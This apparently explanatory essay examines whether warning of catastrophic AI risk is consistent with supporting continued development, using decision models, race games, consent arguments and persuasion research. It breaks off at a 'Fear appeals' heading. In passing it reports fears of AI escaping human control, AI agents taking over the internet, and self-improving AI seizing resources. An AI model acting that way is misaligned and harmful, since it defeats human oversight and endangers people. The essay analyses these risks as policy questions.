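# How acknowledging catastrophic technology risk relates to support for innovation

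## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Some people who warn that a technology could cause a catastrophe also argue that its development should continue. Some scientists argued this about nuclear power and gene splicing decades ago. Most recent examples concern artificial intelligence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to slow down how quickly they make their models more capable. He listed dangers including losing control of AI systems and the use of AI in bioterrorism. He also thought AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he did not propose to stop building it. On 9 November Anthropic released an improved model in two versions, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The same month Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier,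 Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI firms had signed a petition on the same theme by late July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of their capabilities without stopping it, whereas a pause is a temporary halt to a defined kind of development.

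When a speaker warns that a technology could cause a catastrophe but supports continuing to develop it, a listener may reasonably wonder whether anyone who believes the warning can sincerely support continuing. A listener may also wonder whether such a speech turns people against the technology, reassures them, or leaves their views unchanged. Both questions depend on words that different writers use very differently.

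### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of society. Existential risk is the part of that risk where the harm would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects.

Lawmakers and scholars use very different thresholds for "catastrophic". California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited an academic volume on catastrophic risks, set it at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, as Baum (2009) reports in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples. *The AI Risk Spectrum*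 (2025) uses a threshold of about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, affected, though not necessarily killed.

In the opening example, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is more than a hundred times California's dollar threshold but well below Bostrom and Ćirković's. He expected the damage to grow if AI became more powerful without guardrails, so it could eventually reach their threshold too.

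Definitions of "existential risk" vary. The U.S. Code limits the term to human extinction. Most scholars also include futures in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "AI extinction risk" as a separate, narrower term. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys the rival definitions and discusses whether the loss that counts is one of potential or of expected value. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reserves "catastrophic" for disasters from which humanity could recover, which excludes existential ones. The more common usage treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. It suits the present question better, because speakers who warn of AI switch between the two terms and audiences rarely distinguish them.

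*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) separates several senses of "risk," including the cause of an unwanted event and the probability of one. In the usual technical sense, which Baum gives, risk is probability multiplied by magnitude, so a 1% chance of 10 million deaths comes to 100,000 expected deaths. Everyday speech leaves out the probability. Two people can therefore agree that AI "is an existential risk" when one thinks the probability is 0.5% and the other thinks it is 50%, and that difference alone may well lead them to disagree about what to do.

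### The combined position and its neighbours

The combined position is the view that a technology carries a serious catastrophic risk and that its development should still continue, usually under conditions. It joins a belief about what could happen to a judgement about what people should do. Amodei's conditions include outside evaluators working inside each AI company and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. In the November essay he also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible.

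Someone who denies the risk rejects the belief but keeps the judgement. Accelerationism is the view that people should develop technology, AI above all, as fast as possible. An accelerationist need not deny the risk. A person could put the chance of disaster at 5% and still want full speed, and would then hold the combined position without conditions.

Opponents of a technology reject the judgement. Some do so because they accept the belief about catastrophe. Others haven't thought about catastrophe and object to lost jobs or higher electricity bills, so opposition to AI is poor evidence that a person fears a catastrophe.

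Dramatising the risk means talking about it vividly. A speaker who describes extinction in detail may want AI banned, or may want investors to notice how powerful the product is, and the vividness alone does not show which. A dry table of probabilities can also contain a far higher estimate of the danger than a vivid speech.

Supporters of a pause are hard to classify. A pause is temporary by definition, so a person can acknowledge the risk, want two years without new models, and still want development to continue afterward. Others sign a petition for a pause hoping that work never resumes. Pollsters who ask only about the pause cannot tell the two groups apart.

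### What counts as support for innovation

Supporting innovation means wanting people to develop a technology. Researchers can measure this support in at least four ways: approval of developing the technology, support for public funding, preferred pace of development, and willingness to use the technology.

These measures come from largely separate research communities. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, describe traditions that study consumers' acceptance of products, people's willingness to hand decisions to machines, and adoption by society at large. They warn against inferring one kind of answer from another, since a person may support a use of AI without intending to use it. Conversely, Gallup (2026) describes young American adults growing more negative about AI despite having adopted it.

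One person's results can differ widely across the measures. Ines, an invented respondent, is a hospital pharmacist who thinks there is a small but real chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in her lifetime. A pollster asks her five questions.

| Measure | Question | Ines's answer | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of development | Should companies and universities go on developing advanced AI? | Yes, because it may find new drugs | High |
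| Public funding | Should the government spend more on AI research? | Yes, on medical research | High |
| Preferred pace | Is AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | Too quickly | Low |
| Willingness to use | Would you use an AI assistant in your daily life? | No | Low |
| Regulation | Has the government done too much, too little or about enough to regulate AI? | Too little | Wants more |

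Ines would seem an enthusiast to a journalist who saw only her first two answers, and a sceptic to one who saw only the next two. Averaging the four measures of support would put her in the middle of the scale, with people who gave neutral answers to every question. Her nephew, who uses a chatbot all day and would vote to shut the industry down, might also score in the middle.

Even a poll question that seems close to the topic can fail to measure support for innovation. YouGov (2026) found that most Americans think companies invest too much in AI, but someone could think that about private investment and still want a public laboratory. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* includes a Fox News poll in which 59% answered "too quickly", but both Ines and a committed opponent of AI would give that answer.

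Support for regulation should be measured separately from support for innovation, because a person can favour both. Many people seem to do so with AI. Gallup, in research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, found that Americans favour their country's advancement in AI while giving priority to safety rules. Survey answers also depend on wording. In a 2021 survey that Dreksler and colleagues review, far more people wanted "careful management" of AI than wanted government regulation of it. Calls for rules can also have motives other than caution. Critics of AI companies often suspect regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has drawn this accusation.

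### Compatibility, prevalence and influence

Arguments about the combined position tend to run together three questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether it is logically consistent to believe that a technology is dangerous and still favour continuing to develop it. Only argument can answer this, not opinion polls, because millions of people can hold contradictory views. An analyst has to spell out what further beliefs and values would make the two positions consistent, for instance that careful builders can reduce the danger, or that others will build the technology anyway. Consistency is a fairly weak test, since a consistent position may still rest on false premises.

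Surveys and speakers' texts are the evidence for whether people in fact hold both views. A survey has to ask the same respondents both questions, because separate results leave the overlap uncertain. If 60% of a population see a serious risk of catastrophe and 60% want development to continue, the two groups add up to 120%, so at least 20% must hold both views, and as many as 60% could. If each figure were 50%, the overlap could be zero. Texts show what a speaker has said in public, but the speaker may not be sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. This is relevant to how far to trust him and who should set the pace, but not to whether his two claims are consistent.

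The remaining question is whether hearing about a technology's dangers changes how much people support it, and whether hearing the case for it changes how dangerous it seems. Experiments give the best evidence. A survey that finds worried people less supportive can't settle the question, because their dislike of the technology may have come before the worry. History is even weaker evidence of cause, since famous warnings usually coincide with accidents, price changes and elections.

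Several terms from the study of persuasion recur in the experiments:

- A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. The same AI system can appear as a medical tool or as a weapon.
- A two-sided message states the case against its own conclusion. A speech in favour of AI which admits that AI could kill millions is two-sided, and it becomes refutational once the speaker also answers the objection.
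- A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat to the audience.
- Efficacy is the belief that a proposed response would work and that people can carry it out.
- The affect heuristic is the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits from one overall good or bad feeling about it. For people who judge in this way, news of a danger may make the benefits look smaller too, though nobody has mentioned the benefits.

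### How to read an experiment or a poll

A survey experiment is a poll in which chance decides what each respondent reads before answering. In a poll of 2,000 people, for example, a computer might randomly assign half to read a warning about AI and the other half, the control group, to read something unrelated. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from what they read. If 47% of those who read the warning want AI development to continue, compared with 52% of the control group, the estimated effect of the warning is a drop of 5 percentage points.

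The choice of control group determines which effect an experiment measures. To learn what an admission of danger adds to a case for development, researchers have to compare people who read only the case with people who read both. Comparing people who read both with people who read nothing would mix up the two effects. The fullest design has four groups, which read the admission alone, the case alone, both, or neither.

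Preregistration means that researchers publicly file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data. By the usual standard, a test has a 5% chance of showing an effect where none exists. A team that runs 20 independent tests where no effect exists has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and without a filed plan it can present that result as the one it had predicted.

The margin of error describes how far a survey's percentage is likely to stray from the true figure because the pollsters questioned a sample and not everybody. For a simple random sample of *n* people, and a share near one half, the conventional 95% margin is

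$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 US adults, the formula gives a margin of error of ±2.7 points. The centre states ±3.5, presumably in large part because it weighted the answers to match the population, which adds uncertainty. The margin is much wider for subgroups. About 7% of the sample, or some 93 people, expected AI's impact to be very positive, and 43% of them said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The margin on that 43% is about ±10 points before allowing for weighting, so the figure is good evidence that some enthusiasts want more regulation but poor evidence on whether most do.

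The margin of error for a difference between two groups is wider than the margin for either group alone. In the imaginary experiment with 1,000 people on each side, the margin on the difference is about ±4.4 points, so the drop of 5 is barely large enough to distinguish from chance. Many real effects of a short text may be smaller than that, and a study that reports "no effect" may have had too few participants to detect one.

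This arithmetic doesn't account for bad samples or loaded questions. A probability sample gives everyone in the population a known chance of selection, whereas a quota sample fills targets for age, sex and so on from whoever is available. Of 112 AI opinion studies for which Dreksler and colleagues had the information, only 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments. They also found that 88% of the questions in their database asked what people know or think about AI, 4% what they feel and 7% what they do, so it contains little evidence about emotion or behaviour. On wording, they cite a British survey in which 43% of adults said AI's risks and benefits were about equal, 28% said the risks were greater and 14% said the benefits were. Reporting only the last two figures would make the public look more pessimistic.

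## Arguments for accepting a catastrophic risk and continuing development

A person who thinks a technology might kill millions of people can still want it built if they expect it to do enough good. How much good is enough depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how well people would fare without the technology.

### Stopping, continuing and waiting

Give a catastrophe the value 0. Let $B$ be the value of the future if the technology succeeds, and $S$ its value if people stop developing it. If the chance of catastrophe is $p$, continuing has an expected value of $(1-p)B$, which is more than $S$ when

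$$p < 1-\frac{S}{B}$$

If success is worth 100, stopping is worth 80 and extinction is worth 0, continuing is the better choice at any risk of extinction below 20%. Someone who thinks stopping is worth 95 should accept a risk of no more than 5%. These two people could agree that the risk is 10% and, without inconsistency, disagree about whether to continue. A disaster with many survivors might be worth 40 instead of 0, which would raise the limit for the person who values stopping at 80 from 20% to about 33%.

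Developers can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose waiting cuts the risk from $p_0$ to $p_1$ and costs a share $d$ of the benefit, for instance because some patients die before a cure arrives. Waiting is worth $(1-p_1)(1-d)B$, which beats going ahead at once when

$$d < \frac{p_0-p_1}{1-p_1}$$

If waiting cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, the right-hand side is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. A five-year wait passes this test if each year of waiting reduces the benefit by 1%. If each year reduces it by 2%, a two-year wait passes but a three-year wait fails.

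Continuing more slowly can therefore be the best choice. Suppose success is worth 100 and delay reduces that value by 3%. Going ahead at once is worth 90, and waiting is worth about 92. If stopping is worth 80, waiting is the best option and stopping is the worst. If stopping is worth 91, it is better than going ahead at once, but waiting is still best. In either case, a person could consistently oppose both a rush and a ban. If stopping is worth 95, it is the best option.

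The model leaves out future generations. It also ignores who faces the danger, whether they agreed to it, and how anyone could know $p$.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) used standard economic assumptions to derive a limit on the tolerable risk from AI. He compared a world without advanced AI, where consumption grows by 2% a year, with one where AI raises growth to 10% but carries a one-off risk of killing everyone. The limit is 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it.

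His answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling that even infinite consumption can't lift. Jones assumed that a year of life is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year, and found these limits on the risk of extinction:

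| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ of 2 or 3, greater wealth alone justifies accepting very little risk. Longer lives justify far more, because cures and catastrophes are both measured in years of life, and the ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't apply to them. In this model, the promise of medicine is a much better argument for AI than the promise of riches.

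Jones found that giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the tolerable risk from AI, depending on the benefits AI brings. If AI only made people richer, the tolerable risk fell as he gave the distant future more weight, reaching zero in the limit. But if AI also halved the death rate, giving the future more weight could push the tolerable risk above 90%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives.

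I would not rely on that last figure, and Jones's own caveats are reasons to treat all of the figures with caution. He treated a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he noted that many people think extinction is worse. He also left out the option of delaying development while safety improves. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, added pauses to the model, and a later correction to the code showed that a pause is the best policy in some cases.

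### When to launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is mainly about whether to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The limit is this high mostly because of the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if success gave people 60 more years instead.

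Bostrom then let the risk fall over time as safety research advanced, while people went on dying of ordinary causes. For a starting risk of 50%, and with future years counting as much as present ones, his formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

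Bostrom argues for the longest delays when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it barely improves, waiting gains little, and if it improves very fast, a short delay is enough. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a working system to study. He therefore favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

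These results count only the interests of people already alive, as Bostrom states. On his assumptions, cutting the risk from 10% to 5% justifies waiting about two years. But someone who cares chiefly about humanity's whole future would measure the harm of waiting by the chance that some other disaster ends humanity in the meantime. If that chance were 0.1% a year, the same cut in risk would justify waiting more than 50 years. Even from that viewpoint, the best level of risk may be above zero. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though he called such estimates very speculative.

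In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The label fits the first half of Bostrom's advice better than the second.

### Whether faster progress can lower the total risk

Waiting does more harm if the world is already dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of risk. State risk comes from living with a technology, such as nuclear weapons, and recurs every year. Transition risk comes from developing something new, such as an AI whose effects nobody knows in advance.

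Faster development improves the odds of survival if the only risk is state risk, which depends on how long humanity stays in a dangerous stage. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage that carries a 1% risk of extinction each year before it reaches safety. The chance of survival is about 67% if the stage lasts 40 years and about 82% if faster progress shortens it to 20. If people halt progress during this stage and remain in it, the chance of survival keeps falling toward zero. Wealth may also help, since richer people gain less from extra consumption and will give up more of it for safety. Risk could then rise and later fall as an economy grows.

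The case for faster development is weaker for transition risk, the danger that comes from developing a new technology. If this danger grows in proportion to the speed of development, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk for half as many years, and the total stays the same. If running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another, going faster can raise the total. Loss of control over a new AI system, the danger that worries many AI researchers most, seems to be mostly a transition risk, so the argument is weakest there.

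Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for faster AI development also requires that AI speed up technology across the board and that policymakers balance consumption against safety well. The second requirement is doubtful. In one of their examples, safety policy follows a fixed timetable instead of responding to new technology, and acceleration reduces humanity's chance of long-run survival from above zero to zero. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* made a related objection to an earlier version of the work, arguing that a country that fears conquest may spend money on dangerous technology however rich it is.

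*Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, concludes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's research that "risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." This goes well beyond their argument. They say their result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate AI deployment or whether to slow particular kinds of AI, so a reader could accept all their mathematics and still support slowing frontier AI development.

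### Protective technologies first

Bostrom introduced the concept of differential technology development, which means slowing some technologies while speeding up others. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies alter the dangerous thing itself, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Defensive technologies protect people from it, as vaccines do from a virus. Substitutes replace it, as solar power can replace coal.

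The order of inventions can matter even if every possible technology arrives eventually. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg imagines a history in which people developed vaccines before long sea voyages, preventing the massive pandemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

Under Bostrom's formula, extra safety research could benefit both people who want AI soon and people who want it to be safe. If it made an initial 50% risk of catastrophe fall by half each year instead of by a tenth, the best wait before launch would shrink from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to 3%.

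Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called a similar idea "d/acc" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defence and decentralisation, among other things. Buterin wants faster progress on technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as protection against pandemics and more secure software. He also distrusts plans that put a central authority in charge of everyone's safety, whereas Sandbrink and colleagues address their proposal largely to governments and research funders.

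Both approaches require people to predict which technologies will protect and which will harm. Sandbrink and colleagues think this is sometimes possible. It is often hard with AI, because a system that finds software flaws for defenders to repair can also find them for attackers. Following differential development may also mean halting a technology altogether. It supports accepting the risk and continuing development only where the dangerous technology brings benefits that no safer substitute can match, or where nobody can stop its development.

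### The rival who will build it anyway

Company leaders and politicians often say that if they stop, somebody less careful will build the technology. If they are right, stopping is less valuable than it seems. Suppose success is worth 100, catastrophe is worth 0, and stopping is worth 95 if nobody else builds the technology. For a careful developer with a 10% risk of catastrophe, continuing is worth 90, so stopping is better. But if a rival with a 20% risk would certainly take the developer's place, stopping is worth only 80, and continuing is better. The two choices are equally good when the chance of the rival stepping in is one in three.

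The argument is valid, but it depends on the careful developer displacing the rival. If both keep building, the careful developer may only have added a second danger. The argument also depends on the developer being right that it is the careful one, and every competitor can make the same claim.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analysed the decision whether to build as a game between two developers, each able to start an AI that designs better AIs. A developer who builds gains 1, but a project does expected damage *r* to both. The best choice depends on *r* and on whether a second project adds to the damage.

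| Damage *r* | Does a second project add damage? | Best reply if the rival builds | Best reply if the rival refrains | If both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | Build | Build | Both gain |
| 3/4 | Yes | Build | Build | Both lose |
| 3/2 | Yes | Refrain | Refrain | Both lose |
| 3/2 | No | Build | Refrain | Both lose |

The second row is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does, yet both would prefer that neither built. Conitzer thinks the last row is closer to what people mean when they say that a rival will do it anyway. He compares it to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived alone, but if one is going to light some, the danger already exists and the other may as well enjoy candles too.

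Critics object that the race argument creates the race it describes, and they are right when each developer builds only because it expects the other to build. Conitzer suggests that this expectation could survive from a time when the technology was less dangerous. A defender can reply that the expectation may still be correct, and that one company can't change it by leaving the race. But in that case both sides would be better off if neither built, so anyone who sincerely makes the race argument has a strong reason to seek an agreement not to build.

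A related criticism is that talk of catastrophe intensifies the race to develop AI. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) trace this criticism to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*. They find no evidence that such talk caused the growth in AI hype and investment, and consider the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation.

Past bans offer mixed evidence on whether an agreement to restrict frontier AI would hold. According to Sandberg's review, bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it and a single body makes the decision. The world largely gave up blinding laser weapons and human cloning, but attempts to contain encryption and recreational drugs failed. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which makes it easier to control, but many companies and governments want it badly.

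In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty that would cap the computing power used to train an AI. He recommends a fixed period of limits, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. A way out of the limits matters because Bostrom fears that a pause could become a permanent ban. Bostrom also warns that a pause could push the work into secret or military programmes.

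A leading developer can slow down a little without any treaty. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The leading developer could use some of its lead to work on safety and still be ahead. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. The race argument is therefore no reason for a leading developer to refuse a delay shorter than its lead.

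### Risk without consent

Bostrom's surgical patient chooses to have the operation, whereas AI developers would put everyone at risk. Many people think it is wrong to expose others to serious danger without their agreement, even when the odds are in their favour. An argument from expected value can't answer this objection, because it adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are.

One reply to the objection that people haven't consented to the risk draws on Bostrom's figures. About 170,000 people die every day, and people whom AI might have saved didn't consent to a halt either. If everyone affected had a veto, a healthy person could block development, but a dying patient could also block a ban. This reply only partly succeeds, because many moral traditions hold that endangering someone is worse than failing to rescue them.

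Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones likewise found that people with low incomes would rationally accept more risk for higher living standards. But the people with most to gain in these models have little say in the decisions of the Californian companies developing the technology.

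Societies impose some risks on people who object, for example when a government licenses a chemical plant. They usually justify this with a public procedure, a right to challenge the decision, and compensation for those harmed. Nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction, and no existing procedure represents everyone whom AI could kill. The objection to imposing risk without consent is therefore very strong against a company that decides alone. It is weaker against development under rules that governments have agreed, which some people who acknowledge the risk and support continuing ask for.

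### Probabilities that nobody knows

In another version of his model, Jones assumed that each year of using AI carries the same risk of extinction. With γ at 1 and a risk of 1% a year, the best policy was to use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With a risk of 2% a year, the best policy was never to start. Jones called both risk figures "completely made up". The calculation seems useless as a guide if one percentage point can reverse the recommendation and nobody can measure the risk that precisely.

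Defenders of the model can say that people who want to stop development are also judging that the risk is too high for the benefits, even if they refuse to calculate it. The model also doesn't always need an exact probability. If the limit is 20%, the decision is the same whether the true risk is 1% or 5%. But the model can't settle the decision when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the limit, as they easily could with AI.

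Uncertainty about the size of a risk can be a reason to continue slowly. Suppose success is worth 100, stopping is worth 90 and catastrophe is worth 0, so going ahead is better than stopping only if the risk is below 10%. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 30%, the average is 15.5%, which favours stopping over going ahead at once. But suppose a test could reveal the true risk while reducing the value of success by 2%. Developers could then go ahead if the risk was 1% and stop if it was 30%. That plan is worth about 93.5, more than either stopping or going ahead without the test.

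The plan depends on a good test and on people who will obey the result, and for AI both are in doubt. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which developers could safely let AI improve itself. The suggestions ranged from repairing security flaws to preventing the AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the members were imagining fundamentally different outcomes, which is a worse problem than disagreeing about a number. Bostrom simulated a series of safety tests and found that they improved the expected outcome. But the tests he assumed could seldom distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, so they would give little help to a developer whose limit was 15%.

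## What psychology predicts about messages that admit danger

The arguments for continuing assume that a person can change their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe without changing their estimate of the value of success, and vice versa. Psychologists have found that many people don't judge the two separately. They have also studied what happens when a speaker concedes a point to the other side or frightens an audience. Most of this research concerned everyday subjects such as food preservatives, advertising and smoking. The theories give conflicting predictions about a speaker who says that a technology could kill millions and still argues for building it.

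### The affect heuristic

Among real technologies, risk and benefit tend to go together, if anything. People may tolerate a dangerous technology if it is very useful, but they usually ban one that is useless. But *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that people who judged an activity high in risk tended to judge it low in benefit, and that this depended on their overall opinion of it. Someone who likes nuclear power, for example, tends to think it both safe and useful.

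Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their overall feeling about it, because that is quicker than weighing evidence. The words "nuclear power", for example, bring to mind images that each carry a good or bad feeling, and these combine into the overall feeling. On this account, a frightening fact about nuclear power makes that feeling worse, so people also rate its benefits lower.

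If the feeling is a shortcut, people in a hurry should rely on it more. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two ratings, which is −1 if they move in perfectly opposite directions and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it. The stronger negative correlation under time pressure fits the theory, but the sample was small. When the researchers instead calculated the correlation across items for each student, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

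Their other experiment tested something closer to a public warning. At the University of Oregon, 219 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a paragraph about each, and rated them again. Each student's paragraphs described only high risks, only low risks, only high benefits or only low benefits. One paragraph described nuclear power's good safety record without mentioning any benefits. Among students who read it, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

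Individual students' ratings were much less predictable than the averages. A paragraph shifted the rating it was about in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved in the direction the theory predicts in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the Oregon experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, and preregistered their plan. These were the average changes in the rating that each paragraph did not discuss:

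| Subject of the paragraph | Other rating | Predicted change | Actual change (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. Warnings also reduced perceived benefit more than praise reduced perceived risk, although nobody had checked that the warnings and praise were equally strong.

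The theory predicts that a warning will lower support for a technology even if the speaker never mentions its benefits. Suppose a listener values success at 100, stopping at 80 and catastrophe at 0, so they would accept a risk of up to 20%. They think the risk is 15%. A warning that makes success seem worth only 90 lowers their limit to about 11%, so they would now want to stop even if they still thought the risk was 15%. Neither research team tested this last step, because they asked about risks and benefits but not whether development should continue.

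Critics of the theory doubt that feelings cause the effect. People asked how beneficial something is may reasonably subtract the harm before answering, or they may take "risky" to mean "bad". Finucane and colleagues accepted that they had not ruled out such explanations, and Efendic and colleagues say the same of their replication. The cause matters to a speaker who wants to prevent the effect, because if listeners are only subtracting harms from benefits, discussing both might help them judge each separately.

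Efendic and colleagues had 192 people in their British sample read about both the risks and the benefits, much as the audience of a combined message would. The researchers left this group out of the analysis because it could not test the effect they were trying to replicate.

### Two-sided messages

Near the end of the Second World War, psychologists led by Carl Hovland tested two radio talks on American soldiers. Both argued that the war against Japan would be long, but only one mentioned Japan's weaknesses. The talks were about equally persuasive overall, but the two-sided talk worked better on soldiers who had disagreed at the start, and the one-sided talk on those who already agreed.

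Later researchers offered competing explanations of when an admission helps. According to the discounting hypothesis, listeners expect an advocate to hide the weak points of a case, so they discount what the advocate tells them. An advocate who volunteers one seems more honest, so listeners give more weight to the rest of the case. Other researchers used the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of when people think carefully about a message, and suggested that the result would depend on whether the audience was already favourable, as it had with the soldiers.

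Allen (1991), in *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, tested the discounting hypothesis and the elaboration likelihood model by pooling the results of earlier experiments. Two-sided messages persuaded more people than one-sided messages when they answered the opposing argument, and fewer when they left it unanswered. Allen concluded that the results fitted only the discounting hypothesis.

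Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis covered 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. Outside advertising, O'Keefe found the same pattern as Allen. He also found that speakers who raised an objection became more credible only if they answered it. Those who left it unanswered had given their listeners a reason to disagree. The discounting hypothesis alone doesn't explain this difference in credibility, since both kinds of speaker had been candid.

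In advertising, however, O'Keefe found no reliable advantage for messages that answered an objection, though he had few studies. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis, which covered only advertising, found that admitting a flaw tends to make an advertiser more credible. But advertisers choose which flaws to admit, and they usually choose small ones, so the studies outside advertising are probably the better guide to messages that admit a risk of mass death.

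On this evidence, admitting a catastrophic risk should increase support for a technology only if the speaker also answers the objection that the risk raises. A speaker who holds the combined position can't deny the danger, so they have to argue that it isn't a good enough reason to stop, for example because a less careful rival would build the technology anyway. Listeners may find this answer weak, since it leaves them in as much danger as before. They may also not see the admission as candid if they suspect that a company is using it to advertise the power of its product.

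The average effects are small. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices, including whether to present one side or two. The typical average effect was a correlation of about 0.10, roughly the difference between a message that persuades 55% of its audience and one that persuades 45%. Results also varied so much between studies that the version with the better average could easily do worse in the next study, even when O'Keefe and Hoeken accounted for the conditions that were supposed to matter. Answering every objection is therefore good general advice for speechwriters, but they can't count on it to work for a particular speech.

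### Fear appeals

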